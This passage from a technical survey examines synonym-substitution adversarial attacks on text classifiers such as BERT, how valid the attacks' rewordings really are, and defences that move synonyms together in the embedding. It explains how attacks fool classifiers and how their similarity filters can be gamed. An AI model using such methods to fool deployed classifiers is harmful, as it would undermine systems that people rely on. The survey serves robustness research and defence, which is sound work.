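Morris and colleagues then looked for filters strict enough to satisfy readers. They used ratings of single word pairs to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 in counter-fitted vectors, up from TextFooler's 0.5. For vectors of length 1, this reduces the maximum distance from 1 to 0.45. For whole texts, they required a similarity of at least 0.98, measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a passage into a single vector. They added both thresholds and the grammar checker to TextFooler and attacked BERT again.

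| Test set | Mean rating, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all three and on two collections of sentence pairs. Most of the drop came from the word threshold. Without it, the success rate on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

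The synonym sets of Yang and colleagues nominally come close to this standard. Their radius of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875 for vectors of length 1. Alzantot and colleagues state the same radius for the genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues give the attack's threshold as a similarity of 0.75, which follows if 0.5 limits the squared distance. Word pairs with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.875 therefore count as synonyms under one reading of the radius but not the other.

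Hauser and colleagues reached the harshest verdict, although two of them, Meng and Wattenhofer, had built a substitution attack themselves. They asked workers about individual replacements in a window of eleven words and called a replacement valid if its average rating exceeded 5 on a seven-point scale ("somewhat agree"). Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. Most attacks replace several words, so the researchers estimated the share of valid adversarial texts as

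$$P(\text{valid}) = \sum_i p(i) \, q^i,$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words and $q$ is the share of valid replacements. With $q = 0.24$, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. The sum comes to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so between 96% and 99% of successful attacks would be invalid.

That estimate assumes that the replacements in a text are independent and that a single poor one disqualifies the whole text. This seems too strict for judging a classifier, because a clumsy synonym in the plot summary doesn't turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one.

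In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people the more relevant question, whether a text was positive or negative. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words, some of them altered by one of nine attacks on classifiers. Participants correctly labelled 88.8% of unaltered texts and 71.9% of altered ones. They correctly labelled 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE, which is hardly better than guessing, and 74.8% of those altered by PWWS. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below that for unaltered texts. The classifiers had mislabelled all the altered texts, so most of the TextFooler texts misled the classifiers without misleading readers.

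Even so, participants rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, about midway between "somehow" and "almost". A review can still express the same opinion because of the words the attack didn't change. The label test is the right way to decide whether the classifier made a mistake, but the claim about misplaced synonyms also requires the exchanged words to be synonyms, which the test can't show.

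In a news example from Singh and colleagues, the attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate", changes they describe as subtle. The article's topic is presumably the same afterwards, so a new label would be an error. But the Senate is only one chamber of Congress, so an embedding should keep the two words apart.

In fact-checking, a difference in meaning between a word and its substitute could change whether a claim is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with a masked language model's suggestions. Human judges found that 7% of its examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those examples targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which probably forced more drastic changes, so the figures don't apply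 to film reviews.

### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that PWWS does so poorly with readers because it mixes up word senses. It takes its replacements from WordNet, which gives "recommend" one set of synonyms for expressing a good opinion, including "commend", and another for pushing for something, including "urge" and "advocate". PWWS merges the sets, so "I highly recommend it" can become "I highly urge it". Opposites cannot explain the problem, because WordNet lists antonyms separately from synonyms.

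One study examined 4,140 adversarial texts that PWWS had produced by replacing 26,600 words in AG News articles to fool BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense the article used. Another 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun for a verb.

For static vectors, this shifts part of the blame from the embedding to the synonym list. The vector of "urge" averages over all uses of the word, so if it lies far from "recommend", that is because people mostly use the two words differently. A classifier that reacts to the exchange is responding to a real difference in usage, and the error is in the synonym list, which pairs the words regardless of the sentence.

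Counter-fitted vectors and BERT yield even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News articles, generated 30 candidates for each by three common methods, and used WordNet to sort the candidates by kind. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Form of same word | Other |
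|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These numbers slightly understate how many of the attacks' candidates are good synonyms. WordNet's lists are short, and Zang and colleagues found that it offers no replacement at all for "pie", so even a good candidate for "pie" would count as "other". A program also chose the sense of each word in context, and wherever it chose wrongly, a correct synonym would count as a synonym of the wrong sense. But good synonyms still appear to be rare among the candidates, because such errors would have to be very common to turn 0.22 good candidates in 30 into a respectable share. The ratings by human readers support the same conclusion.

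### Filters that accept opposites

Attacks discard candidate words that score too low on a similarity measure, and these measures are themselves built on vectors. In the toy embedding from the beginning, "wonderful" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "boring" and 0 with "topping". A filter that used those vectors and required a similarity of at least 0.9 would accept "boring", an opposite, and reject "topping", a synonym.

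Counter-fitting largely repairs this fault for single words. Chiang and Lee measured how well a similarity threshold in counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms of the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 for antonyms, 0.627 for synonyms of the wrong sense, and 0.433 for other forms of the same word. The last score is worse than chance because a form such as "recommends" typically lies closer to "recommend" than a true synonym does, so raising the threshold favours these forms over synonyms.

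Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the replacements made by the tightened version of TextFooler were ungrammatical verb forms, and tested the grammar checker that should have caught them. They put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form in each of 1,039 correct texts, and the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. So some of the attacks that still succeeded under the stricter filters did so because the checker missed their grammatical errors.

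Whole-text filters have more trouble with opposites. Suppose a sentence encoder averaged the toy vectors in a window of 15 words. Replacing "wonderful" with "boring" would move the average by $1.41/15 \approx 0.09$, and replacing it with "topping" would move it by $7.07/15 \approx 0.47$. The other 14 words make both changes smaller, but the opposite would still score as the closer match. Real encoders do more than average, but when Chiang and Lee tested the widely used Universal Sentence Encoder, antonyms lowered the similarity score about as little as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left the score above 0.80, and attacks often accept substitutions that score over about 0.85.

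TextFooler also applied its sentence filter loosely. Hauser and colleagues found that the filter compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little at every step. When they corrected this without changing the thresholds, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

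*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) attacks the similarity models used to filter substitutions. While a first-order adversarial example preserves a text's meaning and fools the classifier, a second-order example changes the meaning but is still scored as similar to the original, so the classifier may be right to change its label. To find second-order examples, Morris replaced at least three words of a text with their WordNet antonyms and checked whether the similarity score stayed above the threshold.

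One reviewer wrote that a film might please people who love blaring pop songs but that "young science fiction fans will stomp away in disgust". The attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old", and the Universal Sentence Encoder still scored the two versions as similar. The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because two antonyms can cancel out. Displeasing people who hate pop songs is not so different from pleasing people who love them.

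Across three datasets, Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold, and took this to suggest that most successful attacks may expose real errors in the classifier. The comparison probably makes the filters look better than they are, because the second-order attack can succeed only on texts with at least three words that have plausible antonyms. The Universal Sentence Encoder was the better filter in all nine comparisons with BERTScore, which compares texts using contextual vectors. Yet *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, cites BERTScores above 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack largely preserve a paper's meaning.

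Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, study pairs of unrelated texts that a model rates as equivalent. These semantic collisions are the reverse of adversarial examples. With full access to a model that identifies paraphrases, they used its gradients to compose such texts, and the model classified them as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. It matched a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer with a string of words beginning "Pay off your mortgage". The closeness of "wonderful" and "boring" is a milder form of the same error.

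Substitution attacks don't use gradients to search for collisions, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often their filters fail. But they still select for such failures to some extent. TextFooler uses its sentence encoder to choose among replacements that change the label, so the replacements the encoder overrates most are among the most likely to be chosen.

### "A topping film"

"Topping" passes some of these tests and fails others. A reader of Wodehouse would accept "a topping film" for "a wonderful film", but many others would be puzzled or think of the food sense of the word. If five of ten judges gave the exchange a 5 and the other five gave it a 1, the average would be 3, below the 4 that Morris and colleagues require, even though half the judges saw no change in meaning. A sort based on HyperDic's list of synonyms would put "topping" among the "other" words.

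Whether a reader would give a review the same label after a substitution depends on its other words. A reader who doesn't know the word "topping" can only guess whether "a topping film" on its own is praise, and a classifier with low confidence in its label is behaving much like that reader. In a long review that also praises the acting and the plot, the same reader would skip the odd word and still call the review positive. A classifier that switched to "negative" there would be wrong, whether or not "topping" is a true synonym.

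### Valid substitutions that still work

Even after this filtering, some attacks that use good synonyms succeed. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, had people judge the output of five attacks and counted only the successes that preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Claimed success | Success judged valid |
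|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | Counter-fitted vectors | 80.1% | 45.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.6% | 29.0% |
| Genetic (faster version) | Counter-fitted vectors | 94.3% | 28.8% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 98.8% | 17.8% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 99.6% | 11.7% |

The attacks with the highest claimed success have the lowest valid success. A2T, which applies the most filters of the five attacks, does best with human judges. Average BERTScores did not show this difference, since they were around 95% for all five.

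The share of attacks that still succeeds is smaller under stricter similarity thresholds. It was 5% to 14% in the experiment by Morris and colleagues. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of 0.8 and a sentence similarity of 0.9, 7.5% of attacks on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp still succeeded against BERT. They concluded that BERT is far more robust than the attack papers suggest.

But strict thresholds remove good synonyms along with bad ones. Hauser and colleagues object that a word threshold of 0.9 excludes replacements that their workers had accepted at lower scores. A true synonym that started far from the original word in the embedding space and was missing from the counter-fitting lists, as "topping" might be, will usually fail the threshold. The filter therefore discards the pairs that the claim about misplaced synonyms concerns, so a low attack success rate with the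 remaining pairs is weak evidence about the discarded ones.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the geometric filter with a small language model. They trained it to predict GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well about 13,000 altered texts kept their original meaning. Attacks on BERT could then use only rewordings that the small model accepted. The table shows averages over four attacks on film-review sentences, with GPT-4 used to determine which successes were valid.

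| Filter during the attack | Success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks' own filters | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Judged validity of at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Judged validity of at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% |

With the threshold at 3, the attacks found more valid adversarial examples than with their usual filters. On SST-2, a similar collection of sentences, the valid success rate rose from 19.2% to 42.5%. The ordinary attacks must often have stopped at a bad replacement when a better one would also have changed the label. However, GPT-4 both supplied the training ratings and judged the results, so some agreement between the filter and the judge is built in. Some of the approved rewordings are also unconvincing. In one IMDB review, TextFooler had turned "the greatest movie ever" into "the worst movie ever", and the filtered attack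 produced "the noblest movie ever" instead.

The same trained judge also rated attacks on an LSTM. On film-review sentences, 33.1% of TextFooler's attempts against the LSTM succeeded with a rating of at least 3, compared with 16.0% for BERT. On AG News, the rates were nearly equal, at 6.5% for the LSTM and 5.9% for BERT.

Valid rewordings fool BERT on somewhere between one text in twenty and two in five, depending on the test. The weakness is therefore real, but misplaced synonyms cannot fully explain the near-total collapses reported for the original attacks. Even the valid rewordings may not all depend on synonyms that are far apart. The tightened TextFooler, for example, made BERT call a negative review positive by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". "Film" and "films" occur in much the same contexts and probably lie close together, so the error suggests a classifier whose output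 changes sharply over short distances more than a long distance between the words. One of the first-order attacks by Morris replaced "disgust" with "horror", which might be a better case of distant near-synonyms, but none of these studies reports how far apart the words in its valid replacements are in the attacked classifier's embedding.

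## Moving synonyms together in the embedding

Several defences move synonyms closer together in the embedding. Some of them change only the embedding and train the rest of the classifier as usual, so their results also test the claim that the distance between synonyms causes the wrong predictions.

### One code for a group of synonyms

The most direct way to bring two words together is to replace both with the same word before they reach the classifier. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) does this with the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which sorts the vocabulary into groups and chooses one word from each group as its code. An encoder replaces every word of a text with its group's code, both during training and afterwards. If "wonderful" has the code "great", the classifier receives "a great film" whichever of the two words the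 reviewer wrote. The distance between the two words is then zero, so swapping them has no effect, however sharply the classifier's output changes with its input.

The method goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. When it reaches a word that has no code yet, it

1. finds the word's synonyms, meaning at most ten nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors,
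2. gives the word the code of its closest synonym that already has one, or makes the word its own code if none does,
3. passes that code on to all the synonyms that still lack one.

The order in which words are encoded affects the groups. Suppose that "wonderful" is a listed synonym of "great", "great" of "big" and "big" of "heavy", with no other links. If "great" is encoded first, "wonderful" and "big" get the same code. "Heavy" then gets that code from "big", so the classifier can't distinguish "wonderful" from "heavy". If "wonderful" is encoded first and "heavy" second, "great" joins "wonderful" and "big" joins "heavy". These groups make more sense, but "great" and "big" now have different codes, so an attacker can still exploit that pair.

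Wang and colleagues found that the order had little effect on clean accuracy but a large effect on accuracy under attack. A random order protected the model least, though still more than ordinary training did. For a CNN on IMDB, SEM reduced clean accuracy from 88.7% to 86.8% and raised accuracy under PWWS from 4.4% to 71.1%, in a test on 200 reviews. A radius of 0.5 worked best. Larger groups included words that were not synonyms, and protection declined.

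The researchers tested whether merging words loses important distinctions by replacing a random 10% of the words in AG News articles with arbitrary ones. An ordinary CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But a news article usually contains many words that reveal its topic, whereas the opinion in a film review may depend on a few adjectives.

### Averaging the synonyms' vectors

Alshemali and Kalita (2020), in *Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks*, change word vectors only at classification time and leave the embedding itself as it is. Their method finds the five most important words in a text by misspelling each word in turn and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. It then makes five versions of the text, each with the vector of one important word replaced by the average of the vectors of that word's WordNet synonyms. The classifier labels all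 five versions, and the method outputs the majority label.

The effect on distances is easy to work out when $m + 1$ words are all synonyms of each other. Let $T$ be the sum of their vectors. The word $a$ gets the new vector $(T - v(a))/m$ and the word $b$ gets $(T - v(b))/m$, so the distance between them becomes

$$\frac{d(a, b)}{m}.$$

The distance shrinks to a third if each word has three synonyms, but stays the same if each has only one, because the two words swap vectors. The important words in the experiment had 2.15 synonyms on average, so averaging would roughly halve the distances in this idealised case.

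On 1,280 IMDB reviews, the defence raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 24.6% to 68.0%, and a bidirectional LSTM's from 5.1% to 67.2%. It also raised clean accuracy, from 76.5% to 80.0% for the CNN and from 73.4% to 78.9% for the LSTM. Both networks had low clean accuracy without the defence (Yang and colleagues' undefended CNN reached 89.7% on IMDB), so the vote may partly have corrected errors unrelated to synonyms.

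Averaging also seems too mild to explain such a large recovery, since four of the five important words in each version still have the vectors the attacker chose. The attacks apparently targeted the undefended classifier and stopped as soon as its label changed. That would leave many texts just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in one vector could move them back across it. An attacker who could query the defended classifier would keep substituting words until the majority vote changed.

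### Fast Triplet Metric Learning

Yang and colleagues train the distances between words directly, with a method called Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML). It uses a triplet loss, which compares an item with one that should be close to it and one that should be far away. They first considered applying the loss to whole texts, such as a review, a reworded copy and an unrelated review. But the number of possible rewordings grows exponentially with the length of the text, so they applied the loss to single words instead. If every word is close to its synonyms, a review reworded with synonyms is close to the original too.

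The loss for a word $w$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{tr}(w) = \frac{1}{|S(w)|} \sum_{w' \in S(w)} d(w, w') \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{u \in N} \min\bigl(d(w, u), \alpha\bigr) \; + \; \alpha.$$

The first term is the average distance from $w$ to the words in its synonym set, so reducing the loss pulls synonyms together. The second term uses a set $N$ of eight words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Because of the minus sign, moving these words away from $w$ reduces the loss, but only up to a distance of $\alpha$. Without that cap, training could keep reducing the loss by spreading the words further apart. The final $\alpha$ makes the lowest possible loss zero and, because it is constant, doesn't affect training.

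In the toy embedding from the beginning, "wonderful" is 7.07 from "topping" and 1.41 from "boring". With "topping" as the only listed synonym, "boring" as the only random word, and a cap of 5, the loss is $7.07 - 1.41 + 5 = 10.66$. The loss reaches zero once "topping" has the same vector as "wonderful" and "boring" is at least 5 away.

The researchers set the cap to 0.7 times the average distance between words before training, which is about 6 for GloVe. Most random pairs of words are already further apart than that, so the second term has little effect on them. It mainly pushes apart words that are unusually close, as opposites often are.

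However, FTML has no list of antonyms, so it pushes "wonderful" and "boring" apart only when it happens to draw one as a random word for the other. Suppose "wonderful" occurs 1,000 times in the training reviews and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. Over twenty passes through the reviews, FTML would draw 160,000 random words for "wonderful", and only about three of them would be "boring". Pushing "wonderful" away from "dull" and "tedious" would also help, because the first term pulls synonyms together and would move "boring" with them.

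For each text, FTML adds the average loss of the text's words to the usual classification loss. This also moves synonyms that never occur in the labelled texts. If "splendid" never occurs, ordinary training would not move its vector, but FTML pulls it towards "wonderful" whenever "wonderful" occurs, provided "splendid" is in the synonym set of "wonderful".

### Chains of shared synonyms

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the push and leaves only the pull. The loss is then lowest when every word has the same vector as its synonyms, and therefore as their synonyms too. A chain of synonyms can connect praise to complaint, for instance from "wonderful" through "great", "big", "heavy", "ponderous" and "dull" to "boring". Each neighbouring pair shares a meaning in some context, but the pull alone would give all seven words the same vector.

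When Yang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from zero to 1.2 times the average word distance, clean accuracy was lowest at zero and rose considerably as $\alpha$ increased. They give the same explanation for the low accuracy at zero, that words with several meanings cause all the words connected to them to collapse together. Accuracy under PWWS fluctuated but generally rose and then fell. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.7 times the average distance was a compromise between the two accuracies.

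The push can't remove the conflict altogether. The chain from "wonderful" to "boring" has six links, so if the two ends are 6 apart, at least one pair of neighbours must be 1 or more apart. Whatever the embedding, a classifier that labels "a wonderful film" positive and "a boring film" negative must switch labels somewhere along the chain. Swapping the two listed synonyms at that link changes the label, even though the classifier is right about both ends. This happens because the synonym list ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses.

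### What happens to "substantial"

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference between SEM and FTML with the word "substantial", which belongs to two groups of synonyms that are related but not interchangeable. SEM has to put it in one group and loses its connection to the other. After training with FTML, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to the words in one group, 3.85 to those in the other, and 6.69 to those in an unrelated third group.

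The word did not settle between its two groups of synonyms, probably because the loss uses Euclidean distances, which pull equally hard whether two words are near or far apart. Suppose "substantial" has five synonyms at one point and three at another. If it sits with the five, a small step towards the three increases five distances and reduces three by the same amount, so the total grows and the word stays where it is. If the loss used squared distances, the word would settle three-eighths of the way towards the smaller group.

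FTML therefore treats "substantial" much as SEM does, practically merging it with one group. It preserves some of the connection to the other group, but the distance to that group, 3.85, is still more than half the distance to unrelated words, so replacing "substantial" with a word from that group is still a large move in the embedding.

### Accuracy and training cost

Each cell in the next table gives the percentages for ordinary training, SEM and FTML, in that order. Yang and colleagues, who were also largely responsible for SEM, ran all the tests.

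| Test set | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.7, 87.6, 88.1 | 0.6, 62.2, 81.1 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.1, 86.8, 87.2 | 0.2, 61.9, 79.0 |
| Yelp-5 | CNN | 62.7, 60.1, 59.9 | 1.1, 34.9, 56.7 |
| Yelp-5 | LSTM | 64.8, 61.9, 61.9 | 0.5, 35.5, 57.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers | CNN | 72.6, 70.1, 69.4 | 6.8, 53.8, 65.1 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 74.7, 72.3, 71.4 | 12.2, 57.0, 67.8 |

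For the CNN on IMDB, FTML raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 81.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy then varied little between attacks, at 81.4% under the genetic attack, 81.1% under particle swarm, and 82.4% under the attack that uses only labels. This would be expected if few of the permitted replacements still move a text very far, because a better search would then find little more. The remaining errors may come from words like "substantial".

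Yang and colleagues also tried other distance measures in the loss. Manhattan distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, while Chebyshev distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate.

| Distance in the loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 88.5% | 76.9% |
| Euclidean | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| Chebyshev | 88.8% | 29.0% |

With Chebyshev distance, each training step adjusts only one of a GloVe vector's 300 coordinates, the one in which two words differ most. Yang and colleagues say this makes it hard for training to converge. Synonyms presumably stayed further apart, and the network was much less robust. A contrastive loss, which uses Euclidean distance in a different formula, reached 78.6% under PWWS, so the formula seems to matter less than whether the words come together.

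On IMDB, a pass through the training texts took about one minute for both the CNN and the LSTM, with or without FTML. On Yahoo! Answers, FTML increased the time from 9 to 22 minutes for the CNN and from 13 to 29 minutes for the LSTM. The researchers call the overhead small, and it is small compared with generating adversarial texts during training. One method that does this took 444 minutes per pass for the CNN. SEM took 9 minutes, the same as ordinary training.

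### Freezing the vectors

These results don't isolate the effect of the embedding, because FTML trains the vectors and the rest of the classifier together. Yang and colleagues therefore put the trained vectors into new networks and kept them fixed while training the later layers normally. They did the same with GloVe for comparison. The table shows the results on IMDB.

| New network | Frozen vectors | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PWWS |
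|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GloVe | 89.3% | 0.9% |
| CNN | FTML, from a CNN | 87.3% | 79.9% |
| CNN | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.0% | 79.2% |
| LSTM | GloVe | 89.4% | 1.9% |
| LSTM | FTML, from a CNN | 87.9% | 80.2% |
| LSTM | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.8% | 80.7% |

This is the closest the research comes to a causal test. The CNNs in the first two rows have the same design and kind of training, but changing the vectors raises accuracy under attack by 79 percentage points. The new vectors also work almost as well in a network of a different design, so their benefit can't depend on a close fit with one network's later layers.

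The vectors may contain more than synonym information, however, because FTML's total loss includes the classification loss, which depends on the labels. The paper says that the classification loss trains the later layers but does not say whether it also changes the vectors. If it does, words could be grouped by the opinion they express, as in the task-trained vectors of La Malfa and colleagues, which had a larger guaranteed radius than GloVe on IMDB.

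Labels alone probably don't explain the result. A CNN that started from GloVe and trained in the ordinary way reached only 0.6% under PWWS, slightly less than with frozen GloVe vectors. But labels might help when combined with pulling synonyms together. Training the vectors with the word loss alone, without labels, and then freezing them would test this.

It is harder to tell whether the original distances were too large or the classifier was too steep, because FTML reduces some distances to almost nothing. At a distance of 0.0004, even a classifier with a steepness of 1,000 could change its score by only 0.4, so bringing synonyms this close would protect even an extremely sensitive classifier. The experiment therefore shows that these attacks need some distance between synonyms, but not how much distance an ordinary classifier could tolerate. Moving synonyms only part of the way and measuring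 accuracy at each stage would be more informative.

FTML also pushes non-synonyms apart, which, by the argument about near opposites, might let the later layers be less steep. The frozen vectors combine this change with moving synonyms together, so part of the benefit could come from separating non-synonyms.

### The same lists in training and attack

In these experiments, FTML and the attacks used the same synonym sets. PWWS normally takes its replacements from WordNet, but here it could only try pairs that FTML had moved together. This is a reasonable way to test whether distance matters, but it is a generous measure of how well the defence would work in practice, because a real attacker could use another thesaurus.

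SEM's results suggest how much the list can matter. Its accuracy under PWWS on IMDB was 71.1% in the original test of the CNN and 62.2% when Yang and colleagues repeated it. They attribute such declines to their stronger attack, which allowed eight synonyms per word where the original had allowed four. The definition of a synonym was otherwise much the same, and a different thesaurus would be a bigger change. (The two tests also used different samples of reviews, so not all of the decline need come from the longer lists.)

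FTML could push synonyms apart if they are missing from the list. It treats every word in the random sample as a non-synonym, so if GloVe has placed an unlisted synonym close to a word, training may move the two apart, towards the cap. "Topping" is already so far from "wonderful" that training probably wouldn't push it further away, but it wouldn't pull it closer either unless the two shared a listed synonym.

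Two of FTML's creators later made a similar criticism. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) includes SEM and FTML among the defences that assume knowledge of the attacker's synonyms, an assumption it calls "often unrealistic". It cites two earlier studies in which defences became much less effective when attacker and defender used different synonym lists. The paper does not repeat the test with FTML, so it is unclear how much of the 81.1% would remain if an attacker used WordNet or HowNet.

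### Giving the classifier counter-fitted vectors

One could also give the classifier counter-fitted vectors, but the distances suggest that this would help less than FTML. With vectors of length 1, counter-fitting is meant to place antonyms 1.41 apart, so the bound can protect a synonym only if the synonym is less than half that distance from the original word, or about 0.71.

A listed synonym at a distance of 0.5 meets that condition, but two such replacements could move a text by up to 1.0. After FTML, a hundred replacements of 0.0004 each would add up to only 0.04. Ordinary training could also move counter-fitted vectors apart again unless they were frozen.

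The frozen-vector experiment could have tested this, but Yang and colleagues compared their vectors only with GloVe and, for BERT, with BERT's own. Counter-fitted vectors would also have added intermediate distances between synonyms, which are needed to tell whether the weakness comes from a badly laid-out embedding or an overly steep classifier. If counter-fitted vectors had stopped most attacks, that would have shown that a classifier can be safe without nearly identical vectors for synonyms.

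### Repairs that need no synonym list

More recent defences avoid the problem of mismatched lists by leaving the words where they are and training the classifier so that its output changes less when word vectors shift. Yang, Liu and He train the network on shifted word vectors, as Miyato and colleagues do in their adversarial training. To save time, their method computes each shift in a single step, starting from the direction it found for that text in the previous pass.

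On IMDB, the method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 70.8%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 95.0%. The shifts had a total length of about 0.2 per text, while words in BERT's embedding table are 1.48 apart on average. The network therefore became more robust to replacements that probably moved its vectors much further than the shifts used in training. Reducing the steepness close to the original text was evidently enough to stop many attacks, even though the training did not deliberately bring synonyms together.

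Much of this improvement comes from longer training. The method was trained for 30 passes through the texts, three times as many as the other defences, because each pass took less computation. After 10 passes, its accuracy under TextFooler was only 37.8%, slightly below the 40.5% of the best other defence. Longer training also made an older, slower version of the method more robust, so at least some of the other defences would probably have done better with more passes.

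The researchers also ran TextFooler against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after training it with a defence that uses synonym lists. Accuracy under attack was 51.9%, compared with 74.4% for the method without a list. TextFooler chooses its own synonyms, so this is a fairer test of a list-based defence than one in which the attack and defence use the same list. But it compares two different training methods, and doesn't show how much the list-based defence would have gained if the attack had used its list.

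Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit the steepness explicitly. For each output $i$ and each input coordinate $j$, they calculate a number $M_{ij}$ that the slope never exceeds. If a substitution changes coordinate $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij} \, |\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of these limits to the loss, which favours a network whose output changes less when its input changes. They report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB. Like Yang, Liu and He, they consider it unrealistic to assume a defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Their training doesn't need that knowledge, but their definition of certified robustness still covers only the nearest words within a fixed distance.

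The follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limits curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If $T_{ijk}$ limits the curvature of output $i$ in coordinates $j$ and $k$, their bound becomes

$$\sum_j M_{ij} \, |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} \, |\delta_j| \, |\delta_k|.$$

They describe the resulting guarantee as tighter, but the formula alone can't make it tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit, because $M_{ij}$ applies everywhere, and adding the second sum can only make the total larger. Any benefit must come from training, where penalising curvature may produce a network with smaller slopes.

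They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo, about 23 points above their earlier method. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same texts, and the undefended LSTM of Yang and colleagues classified 74.7% of Yahoo! Answers correctly. If both papers used the same ten-topic collection, the 90.7% is presumably a percentage of the texts that the network labelled correctly before any substitution, not of all texts.

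## Training and certifying over the region that synonyms span

A classifier can tolerate synonyms that lie far apart if it gives the same label to every point between them. One can define a region of the embedding space that contains a word and all its listed synonyms, then train the later layers to keep their output steady throughout that region, without moving the words themselves. Sometimes one can also prove that the label never changes inside the region, which means no permitted substitution can change it. The region's shape matters because a badly chosen region also includes words with different meanings.

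### Ball, box and convex hull

The classifier worked out by hand earlier had "wonderful" at $(2, 1)$, "boring" at $(1, 1)$ and "topping" at $(-1, 4)$, with the score $s = 2x - 3$. At least three shapes can enclose the two synonyms:

- A ball around "wonderful" contains every point up to a fixed distance away. It needs a radius of 4.24 to reach "topping", and "boring" is only 1 away.
- A box has sides parallel to the axes. The smallest one around the two synonyms runs from −1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 4 in the second, so "boring" lies on its lower edge.
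- The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. For two words it is the line segment that joins them. Every point on this segment satisfies $x + y = 3$, but "boring" has $x + y = 2$ and lies outside.

The ball and the box both contain "boring", so no classifier can label either region entirely positive and still label "boring" negative. The hull does not contain "boring", so a classifier can separate the two. The score $x + y - 2.5$ is 0.5 for both synonyms and every point between them, and −0.5 for "boring". This works without moving the embedding of "topping".

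The original score $2x - 3$ ranges from −5 to 1 over the box, so the label remains unproved. Using the hull wouldn't help this classifier either, because "topping" itself scores −5. If "topping" moves to $(1.9, 1.1)$, the first coordinate ranges from 1.9 to 2 within the box, and the score ranges from 0.8 to 1. Every point in the box then has a positive score, which proves the label for both words.

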